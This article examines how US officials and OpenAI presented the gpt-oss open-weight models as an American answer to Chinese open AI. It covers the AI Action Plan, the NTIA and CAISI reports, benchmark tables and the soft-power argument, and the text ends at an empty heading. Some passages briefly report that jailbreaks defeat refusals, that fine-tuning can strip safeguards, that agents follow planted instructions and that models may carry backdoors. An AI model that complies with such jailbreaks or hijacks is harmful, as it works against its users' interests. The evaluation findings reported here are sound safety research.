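# How US policymakers framed gpt-oss as American open-weight AI against China

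## The gpt-oss release and the White House call for American open models

gpt-oss is a pair of AI language models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025 for anyone to download, run and modify. Thirteen days earlier the White House had issued the United States federal government's *AI Action Plan* (2025), a national strategy that called for leading American open models. Officials of the Trump administration welcomed OpenAI's release as a gain in the competition with China, whose companies had spent the first half of 2025 publishing strong models of the same downloadable kind. Behind the welcome stood an argument about influence: developers, firms and governments around the world will build on whatever capable AI is free to take, so the United States should want that AI to be American. The main objection comes from national security, since a model that an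 ally can download is one that an adversary can download too.

### Open weights, closed models and open source

In practice, a trained language model is a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and they determine how the model responds to text. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and customers send text and receive responses through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can copy it, run it on their own hardware and change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples.

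Strictly, "open source" requires more than open weights, though officials and journalists often use the term for such models. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says open-source AI must include the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Someone who has only the weights can use and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it. They also cannot trace where in the training a bias or flaw came in, as the Open Source Initiative points out in its comparison of open weights and open-source AI.

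The Open Source Initiative (2026) reports that the G7's digital ministers approved a non-binding scale of openness on 29 May 2026, in an effort to clarify the vocabulary. The lowest grade, "Weights Available AI", covers models whose licence restricts who may use them or for what. The next, "Open Weights AI", requires the weights and the code for running them to be released under an unrestricted licence. The top two grades are for open-source AI, and both also require the training code. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) sorted 40 prominent models with public weights and found 20 in each of the two lower grades and none in the upper two. Officials who praise American "open-source AI" are therefore almost always talking about open-weight models.

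Publishing weights is also irreversible. A company can fix faults in a closed model, cut off customers who abuse it, or retire it by switching off the servers, but it can do none of this to downloaded copies of an open-weight model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the release, says that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their safety refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written in a July post that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

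### What OpenAI released and what it kept

Both gpt-oss models are text-only reasoning models. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user can set how much reasoning they do. The table gives the main figures from the model card, with reasoning effort at its highest and no outside tools on the mathematics and science tests.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
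| Parameters active at each step | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| File size | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Hardware needed | One 80 GB graphics processor | A device with 16 GB of memory |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4% | 60.7% |

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of the larger model contains 128 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component picks four of them for every token (a word or a piece of one). The hardware has to hold all 117 billion parameters but computes with only about 5 billion at a time. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights to 4.25 bits each, so the larger model fits on one 80 GB processor. At the more usual 16 bits, it would fill about 234 gigabytes and need at least three.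 The smaller model runs on a good laptop. This matters a good deal for the policy argument because a small firm or a foreign ministry could run either model without renting anything from an American cloud company.

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), describes gpt-oss-120b as at "near-parity" with o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed reasoning models, on core reasoning tests. The model card is slightly more cautious and describes it as approaching o4-mini. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, compared with 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for the stronger o3. It trailed o4-mini most in Swahili and Yoruba, by eight or nine points, a weakness in a model that OpenAI recommended to emerging markets.

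Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI declined to test gpt-oss against DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen and left that work to outsiders, although Chinese open models had recently beaten American rivals on key reasoning tests. On the same day, the company's policy newsletter, OpenAI Global Affairs (2025), told its Washington readers in *Open Weights and Open Gates* that OpenAI believed the gpt-oss models were the best and most usable open models in the world. The company's published tests could not show whether this was true, because they compared gpt-oss only with closed OpenAI models.

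OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the models, and sell services built on them, without paying OpenAI, though the company also attached its own usage policy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* notes that the recent wave of Chinese models carried the same licence. Meta's Llama, until then the best-known American family of open-weight models, had tighter terms, which required a service with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a paid licence.

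OpenAI kept nearly everything about how it made the models secret. It described the training data only in outline, as trillions of tokens of text weighted towards science, coding and general knowledge, with hazardous biological material filtered out. It published neither the data nor the full training code, so gpt-oss does not qualify for either open-source grade on the G7 scale. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in a post that Goldman cites that OpenAI had deliberately kept to publicly known techniques so that the release would give away nothing of value to competitors. OpenAI said it had trained the models with its most advanced methods. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because anyone who downloads the weights can see the architecture, which is fairly conventional, but cannot work out the training recipe from them.

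### From DeepSeek-R1 to the August release

OpenAI had published open models before, including the speech recogniser Whisper, but no open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Pressure to change came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with strong results at a much lower reported cost. On 31 January, a user asked Altman about releasing model weights during a public question session on Reddit. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to the full text reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. People tend to leave out the rest of the reply, in which Altman said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not the company's highest priority. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025),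 he also conceded during the session that OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in earlier years.

Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced an open-weight reasoning model and a round of meetings with developers to shape it (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*). He gave a vague reason, writing that other priorities had come first "but now it feels important to do" (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI to release open source model as AI economics force strategic shift*). Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, gave more specific, commercial reasons in a statement that Willison (2025) preserves. He did not mention China, but said that startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

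Altman then delayed the release twice. In June, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, he cited something "unexpected and quite amazing" from the research team. On 11 July he postponed it again for further safety tests and gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, on why the standard for release was higher than usual: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, after tests in which it had tried to turn the larger model to harmful uses.

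OpenAI followed with GPT-5, its new flagship, on 7 August and kept that model's weights closed. Gordon (2025), in *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, thought the open release might prove more consequential than GPT-5. But the models OpenAI gave away were close to one of its smaller closed products, and it began selling a much better model the same week.

Altman named China as a motive most directly after the models were out. CNBC's *OpenAI’s Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China’s next-gen AI threat* (2025) reported on 18 August that he told a small group of reporters at a briefing that, without a release from OpenAI, the world was heading towards being "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He added that this was not the only factor in the decision, but that it "loomed large". The account is believable, since his first public doubts about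 secrecy came within days of the DeepSeek shock. But he gave it after the release, when Washington was eager to hear it, and it adds to the commercial reasons from the spring rather than replacing them. The public record does not show how much each reason mattered.

By release day, OpenAI had made the geopolitical case in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which calls AI models "a form of soft power" and argues that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards that others follow. It offers gpt-oss to foreign governments as a way to build on "US-led rails" and singles out "swing states", countries that might otherwise choose what the company calls autocratic AI.

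### What the Action Plan says about open models

OpenAI was responding to a short passage in the first part of the Action Plan, on innovation. Under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", the passage groups the two together as models that developers make freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) noted that some members of the administration worried that China was profiting from knowledge the United States shared, so this support was somewhat surprising.

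The plan first gives practical reasons for supporting open models. Startups can use them flexibly without depending on a closed provider. Many businesses and government bodies hold sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company, and they can run an open model where the data already is. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. gpt-oss meets the first two needs well but only partly meets the third, because OpenAI released the weights but not the training data.

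The White House also gives a strategic reason. It says the United States needs "leading open models founded on American values", and that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become "global standards" in academic research and parts of the business world. This is more cautious than much of what followed, since the White House claims only that open models could become standards, and only in research and some areas of business. The passage does not mention China or define American values, although the section just before it gives an idea of what the drafters meant by those values. In that section, the White House asks for AI that protects free speech, and tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to examine leading Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

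On the question of who decides, the text is plain. Whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government's part is to "create a supportive environment". It recommends five measures:

- Develop a financial market for computing power, with spot and forward trading as for commodities, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies.
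- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot project at the National Science Foundation.
- Turn that pilot into a lasting operation.
- Publish a new national strategic plan for AI research and development.
- Have the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, bring interested parties together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

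These measures would mostly help people who study or use open models. None pays companies to train open models or requires companies to release them. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) pointed out that the plan also does not encourage federal agencies to use open-source AI, though procurement is one of the stronger tools a government has for building a market.

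The White House encouraged open models in general, but gpt-oss was OpenAI's own project. Altman announced the model almost four months before the Action Plan appeared, and on 11 July he explained that extra safety tests would delay the launch intended for the following week. Without that delay, gpt-oss would have come out before the plan. OpenAI nevertheless wrote on release day that it had designed the models "to meet that moment" and to align with US policy priorities. The models were so nearly finished when the plan appeared that OpenAI can hardly have designed them to fit its wording. OpenAI may have had some influence on the plan. In March it had told the White House office drafting the plan that the country needed both open and closed models, and that together they would encourage the building of AI "on American rails".

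## What administration officials said about gpt-oss

White House officials welcomed gpt-oss quickly but briefly. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote a short post about it on release day. David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto, mentioned it in half a sentence of a much longer post that weekend. Most of what they and their colleagues said that summer was about open models in general or American AI as a whole, and readers can easily mistake it for praise of OpenAI's release.

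### Kratsios on release day

Replying to OpenAI's announcement on 5 August, Kratsios wrote that a year earlier policymakers in Washington "were debating a ban on open weight models". He said the Trump administration had "changed course" from its first day because it wanted the world's best open models to be American products that the country could sell or give abroad. The post ended, "Today, our companies are leading." Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* described the post as a sign that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models. That seems a fair reading, although the words it quotes neither mention export controls nor announce a decision.

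Earlier that day, hours before the launch, Kratsios had spoken in Incheon, South Korea, to ministers from APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. He spoke in the afternoon, and Goldman reported OpenAI's release at 1 pm on the US east coast, which was 2 am on 6 August in Korea. *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025) does not name gpt-oss. In the speech, he offered the ministers packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications, with federal loans and guarantees to help pay for them. He gave one paragraph to open models, saying that governments and their large companies hold sensitive data and so "cannot always employ a closed proprietary model", and that the best open models "may become industry standard setters". Gordon quoted his commitment to open models in an article about OpenAI's release, but Kratsios was restating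 the Action Plan.

Kratsios had explained a week earlier why exports mattered so much to him. CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) records a conversation on 30 July in which he recalled trying, during the first Trump administration, to persuade foreign ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Many refused, and he blamed the United States for having no attractive package to sell them instead. He argued that governments will soon use AI models to handle taxes, health records and campsite permits, and that it would be "a huge problem" if those models were not American.

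### The 2024 debate over a ban

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024, but the agency in charge of the question advised against it. In his executive order on AI, President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to report on "dual-use foundation models" with public weights, meaning powerful general-purpose models that could be used for serious harm as well as ordinary work. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which later became responsible under the Action Plan for promoting open models among smaller businesses, handled the report. According to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332.

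NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the availability of model weights, monitor open models while building the capacity to respond, or accept and even promote openness. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concluded that the government should not restrict the weights for the time being. NTIA (2024) announced this on 30 July 2024, almost exactly a year before Kratsios wrote his post, and presented its recommendations as support for making the main components of powerful models widely available.

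The agency reached this view largely because it lacked evidence either way. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes it as writing that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even with perfect predictions of what a model will be able to do. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. NTIA also admitted that it could offer little insight into future models. It put off restrictions without ruling them out, and wanted the government to collect evidence and prepare actions it might take if the risks grew.

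Kratsios was right that people in Washington had debated restrictions, and some of the "policymakers in DC" outside NTIA may well have wanted an outright ban. But his post leaves out the conclusion of the main official inquiry, NTIA's report, which advised tolerating open weights while watching for trouble. Without that context, a reader would naturally assume that the Trump administration had rescued open models from a government about to prohibit them. He had also said at CSIS that fear drove nearly all of the Biden administration's AI policy, which is a poor description of NTIA's report. The Action Plan did change course by encouraging open weights as a matter of strategy, but the change was smaller than he implied.

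### Whether American companies were leading

Kratsios did not say what American companies were leading in. The strongest closed models in August 2025 were American, so the claim holds for AI in general. But the post was about open models, and for those the claim came into doubt within a day. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results into a single index, published its first figures for gpt-oss.

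| Open-weight model | Developer | Index score | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B 2507 | Alibaba (China) | 64 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | DeepSeek (China) | 59 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 58 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | 48 | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |

Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) ranks the larger gpt-oss model first among American open models and behind two Chinese ones. The model trails DeepSeek by one index point, too small a gap to call DeepSeek better, but its six-point gap behind Qwen3 is harder to dismiss.

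OpenAI's model did lead on efficiency. DeepSeek's model needs more than ten times as much memory, and Artificial Analysis found no model better than gpt-oss-120b that would run on a single H100, the Nvidia processor then common in data centres. Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) reports that Amazon expected gpt-oss to deliver five times as much performance for the money as DeepSeek, though Amazon was about to sell access to gpt-oss. For a ministry with one server, this efficiency could easily matter more than six index points. Kratsios would have been right if he had claimed the lead among open models small enough for one processor.

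Some observers saw the release as evidence that OpenAI was catching up. Gordon wrote that it put American AI in the rare position of "following, not leading". The technology blog Interconnected noted on release day that gpt-oss, like DeepSeek-R1, had a permissive licence, showed users its full reasoning and came with some of its developer's tools. The blog argued that OpenAI would not have released it this way without DeepSeek's example, and welcomed this as a rare case of US-China competition that benefits everyone. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

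### Sacks and Krishnan

On Saturday 9 August, two days after OpenAI launched GPT-5, Sacks published a post that began "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*). He meant forecasts that the leading model would start to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the top models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He allowed that this could change but called the situation "Goldilocks", a word Axios used in its headline, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*.

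Sacks listed open models as one of five features of the favorable situation his post described. He estimated that they offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, which would appeal to customers who care more about control and price than about having the best model. He then wrote that China had "gone all-in on open source" and that it would be good to see more American companies competing, "as OpenAI just did". He also gave Meta some credit. The remark about OpenAI is the only reference to gpt-oss in the post, which is about 600 words long.

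His cost estimate fits gpt-oss fairly well. Artificial Analysis found that cloud companies typically charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens for the larger model, roughly 15% of OpenAI's prices for o4-mini. But o4-mini was one of OpenAI's smaller models, and the post does not show that gpt-oss offered 80–90% of what the best closed models could do.

Kratsios liked open models because he wanted something to export, while Sacks argued that they showed AI had not fallen under the control of one company. Sacks feared above all that corporate and state power would combine to censor people. He also cited competition with China, but he asked for more American releases and never claimed that gpt-oss had put the United States ahead. By July 2026 he was more worried, writing "This is concerning" about the Chinese model Kimi K3 (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters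 Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

A third official, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said at an Axios event on 17 September that "the metric is market share" for judging who is winning. He was talking about the whole American AI stack, the chips, models and applications that the administration wants other countries to use, and Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* does not connect his remark to gpt-oss. Krishnan suggested counting the tokens that each country's systems process. Axios thought this would be very hard, especially for Chinese systems, and open-weight models make it harder. OpenAI can count the tokens that pass through its own servers, but not those processed by a copy of gpt-oss running on a hospital's machines. It is also unclear which country Krishnan's measure would credit when a company runs Alibaba's Qwen on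 Nvidia chips.

### Little reaction from Congress

Public statements by members of Congress about the gpt-oss release itself are hard to find. The praise that Axios collected the next day came from industry. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, said it was important that America "stays in the game". Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, called the release "critically important" and pointed to the Action Plan.

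On 5 August, the day gpt-oss was released, Senator Jon Husted's office publicised a letter about Chinese open models that seven Republican senators had signed four days earlier (*Husted, Republicans to Commerce Secretary*, 2025). The senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to look for backdoors in models such as DeepSeek's R1 and to explain how he would use CAISI, his department's AI testing body, to investigate them (U.S. Senate, 2025). They recalled that Congress had paid billions to remove Huawei equipment from American networks. Some of their concerns, such as user data flowing to servers in China, apply to DeepSeek's app but not to a copy of the weights that an American company runs itself. The senators did not ask for more American open models as a response to the Chinese ones.

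Kratsios appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 10 September to discuss the Action Plan. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) records opening statements by four senators, none of whom mentioned gpt-oss. Republicans Ted Budd and Ted Cruz spoke of the race with China, and Budd wanted AI to spread worldwide "within a U.S.-led technology ecosystem". Democrat Maria Cantwell also backed exporting the American stack and imagined a "tech-NATO" of countries with shared standards. Tammy Baldwin, also a Democrat, objected that the administration was cutting the research budgets that American AI depends on.

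### gpt-oss in the government's test of DeepSeek

On 30 September CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek in response to the Action Plan. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. gpt-oss was the only American open-weight model; GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 are closed. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick called the result a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

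The headline numbers on capability and cost come from the closed models. The announcement says the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model did similar work at 35% lower cost. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5-mini.

gpt-oss on its own did much less well. CAISI printed its scores in a separate column in December 2025, in an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model. The table below gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

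| Benchmark | gpt-oss (open) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | GPT-5 (closed) | Opus 4 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 42.2 | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 49.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 42.6 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 77.7 | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 71.2 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
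| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 82.3 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.9 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

CAISI reported that gpt-oss beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on both cyber tests and lost to it on the other six, by 12 points in software repair, 8 in science and between 3 and 5 elsewhere. The pattern is the same against R1-0528, which DeepSeek released before gpt-oss came out. "American AI dominates" is therefore a fair summary of GPT-5's results but not of those for gpt-oss, the American model that people can download. CAISI's software repair score for gpt-oss, 42.6%, is also far below the 62.4% in OpenAI's model card, probably because CAISI and OpenAI used different agent software and limits on how long a model could work.

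The same page also compares downloads from Hugging Face. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. These figures imply that gpt-oss had at least about twice as many first-month downloads as R1. They support Kratsios's use of the word "leading" better than any of the capability scores do, although a download does not show that anyone went on to use the model.

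The September announcement gives combined security figures for the American models. With a common jailbreaking technique (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow planted instructions that led them away from the user's task. The announcement also reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The combined figures do not show how gpt-oss did, although gpt-oss is the relevant comparison for anyone choosing an open model.

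The developer Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford publishes models with their refusals removed, so he has a stake in the argument. He complained that outsiders cannot reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks, and that the evaluation blurred the difference between DeepSeek's hosted service, which sends prompts to China, and its weights, which users can run locally without sending data anywhere. The second complaint does not refute the hijacking result, because a hijacked agent on a company's own server can still give away passwords. He also said that CAISI had left out other open models, and asked where Llama and Mistral were. He overlooked gpt-oss here, although elsewhere in the essay he calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak", without giving figures. Still, one open model among four American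 ones is too few for a good comparison of open models, and the headline findings on capability and cost did not depend on gpt-oss.

CAISI was more careful than Lutnick, warning that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known "methodological limitations", MeriTalk reports. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls on China, was also less enthusiastic. Its *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) noted that DeepSeek was close to parity in science and mathematics and had improved quickly despite American limits on chip sales. Members of Congress used the evaluation mainly to argue against Chinese models. Darin LaHood, a Republican representative from Illinois, told Axios he hoped it would win more bipartisan support for a bill to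 ban DeepSeek from government devices.

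## The argument that American open models should set the global standard

Kratsios wanted models to export and Krishnan wanted market share, but neither explained in full how the United States gains when a foreign ministry runs a free American model on its own machines. OpenAI came closest, in the release-day essay *Open weights and AI for all*. The essay is promotional and leaves its last step mostly implied. Put in order, the argument runs:

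1. The country whose AI models are most widely adopted shapes the standards that others follow.
2. Open weights win adoption that closed models cannot.
3. A government or company that adopts an American model thereby favours American values and interests.
4. Releases like gpt-oss can win that adoption from Chinese models.

The United States should therefore want its companies to publish strong open models. "Standard" here means the models that most developers, firms and governments build on by default, not a technical specification that a committee has agreed on.

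### Does adoption set standards?

The first premise relies on a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it. OpenAI writes that when many developers share the same tools, every new integration, fine-tune or speed improvement helps all of them. It cites Linux, the free operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, as the precedent.

Much of the evidence for such an effect comes from China. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads developers to improve Chinese models, which attracts more users. In March 2026 it counted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The number had passed 170,000 by 1 December, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises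 a Hugging Face report.

USCC adds that several Chinese advances in model design and training are now industry standards. This only partly supports the first premise, because a competitor can copy a published technique without adopting the model it came from. It also gives little reason to expect gpt-oss to set standards in the same way, since the release had few new techniques to spread if Dylan Patel was right that OpenAI deliberately kept to publicly known ones.

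The comparison between gpt-oss and Linux is weaker than it looks. Linux developers improve one shared program. When a company fixes a fault, the maintainers can read the fix, merge it and ship it to everybody in the next version, and the licence requires anyone who distributes a modified copy to publish the source code. A fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, however, is a separate file of altered numbers, and OpenAI has no practical way to combine thousands of these files into one better model. Apache 2.0 also lets companies keep their versions private. Improvements do accumulate in the software around the model, such as programs that load it and run it quickly, but much of that software runs Qwen just as well.

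It is also unclear whether a country gains much when software written there becomes a default. Linux is good evidence that free software can become a standard, but poor evidence for the national part of OpenAI's argument. Linus Torvalds began Linux as a student in Helsinki in 1991, and its success has given Finland no obvious say over how the world's servers operate.

OpenAI can reply that a publisher loses control of the weights it has released but still controls the next version. If developers expect a better gpt-oss every year, they will design their products around it, and OpenAI can then steer them. This seems right, but it requires steady releases, which Alibaba has kept up with Qwen. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, argues that American open releases are voluntary one-offs that developers cannot plan around, and that this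 is a chief reason they choose Chinese models. It proposes giving American labs antitrust protection for cooperating on security if they commit to releasing capable open models on a predictable schedule.

gpt-oss fits that complaint. In spring 2026 a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models* was asking for a "GPT-OSS-2". OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, dated 25 August, still uses gpt-oss-120b as a test model for the company's new chip. The releases that OpenAI listed between late September and early November 2026 were closed models and products, with no successor to gpt-oss among them.

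### What open weights win, and what the publisher gives up

The second premise is better supported. The Action Plan and Kratsios had both pointed to customers whose data is too sensitive for a closed model. Other customers want to save money. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* says that Chinese models generally lag the best American ones but have caught up in adoption because their open release lets developers download, adapt and run them very cheaply.

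Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. It also reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, were open-weight.

OpenRouter's figures favour open models, though, because the service attracts people who shop around between models, and its data excludes customers such as banks that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla, which advocates open AI, also found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often named the cost of computing as an obstacle, followed by security and compliance, and then maintenance. Half of them used both kinds of model. Open weights reach customers that closed models cannot, but many adopters of an open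 model still pay for a closed one.

A company that publishes a model's weights gains this reach but gives up control. The Manhattan Institute points out that any company with servers may offer the published weights to its own customers, and that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing alone. A ministry that runs gpt-oss itself pays OpenAI nothing and sends it no data, and OpenAI cannot cut the ministry off. These are the reasons the ministry would choose an open model. But the third premise depends on adoption creating some tie to the United States, and open weights attract customers largely because they remove such ties.

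### Values in a model's answers

The Action Plan asks for models "founded on American values", and one possible link between a model and a country's values is what the model writes. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, by asking it politically sensitive questions in four languages and scoring how many Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of them, roughly as many as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English it agreed with 7%, and CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

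CAISI's results are evidence that a model can repeat its home government's views to users abroad, and Chinese-speaking users in Singapore or Malaysia have reason to care. But many of the countries that OpenAI calls swing states would use a model in other languages, in which the Chinese models repeated the party line much less. CAISI compared the Chinese models with GPT-5, so its results do not show how gpt-oss would have scored. The test also covers only subjects on which the party has talking points, so a model's answers could reflect its makers' assumptions about family, religion or business without affecting its score.

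Users can also retrain an open-weight model. A company that dislikes K2 Thinking's answers about Taiwan can fine-tune the model to give different ones, and an authoritarian government can fine-tune gpt-oss to give answers that praise the president. A defender of the third premise can fairly reply that retraining takes money and skill, and that most adopters will leave the political answers unchanged. Defaults matter for that reason. But the governments that most want to control a model's answers are also the most likely to pay to change them, and they are the ones American values would most need to reach.

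### Customers, partners and goodwill

The other possible tie is commercial. *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, objects that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China must supply with all its AI technology. It compares the result to Microsoft Office's long dominance, with American AI as "the foundation and the garden walls" of the world's digital economy. It notes that the EU, India, Canada and Brazil have already begun, in small ways, to reduce their dependence on American and Chinese technology.

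The objection applies most strongly to the full export packages of chips, cloud services and applications. Open weights bind buyers less than any other part of the American stack, and Chatham House itself suggests that they may be an opportunity for middle powers such as Britain, which could build on American models without upsetting their closest ally. Open models should therefore appeal more to American officials who want partners than to those who want dependent customers.

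OpenAI could reply that gpt-oss brings in other business. It placed the model within OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping governments build AI infrastructure. A ministry that starts with a free model may later rent American computing power or buy a stronger closed model. This is plausible, and many software companies use free products this way. But it also makes gpt-oss look more like a first step towards a sale, which is close to what Chatham House feared.

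In an October 2022 email, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model that people could run at home, and to do so "before Stability or someone else does". He thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in the *Musk v. Altman* court case, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage. Altman was referring to Stability AI, a company based in London. He wrote the email almost three years before gpt-oss and did not release the model he described, so it does not prove why OpenAI published gpt-oss. But it shows that an American company can use an open release to compete with an ally's startups as well as with Chinese labs, and a British minister may not see that as favouring shared interests.

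The remaining possible benefit is goodwill, which OpenAI calls soft power, meaning influence through attraction. In CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, published in March 2026, Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen argue that the United States and China both now seek influence through open models, and that Washington should support such models more strongly and encourage permissive licences. Goodwill is very hard to measure, however, and OpenAI's essay offers no evidence that governments which adopt American models become friendlier to American positions. In its newsletter of the same day, OpenAI Global Affairs makes the economic case for open source by praising benefits that society enjoys broadly "rather than captured solely by the original creator". Benefits spread that widely are a good reason to publish a model, but a weak reason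 to expect the publisher's country to profit in particular.

### gpt-oss against the Chinese models

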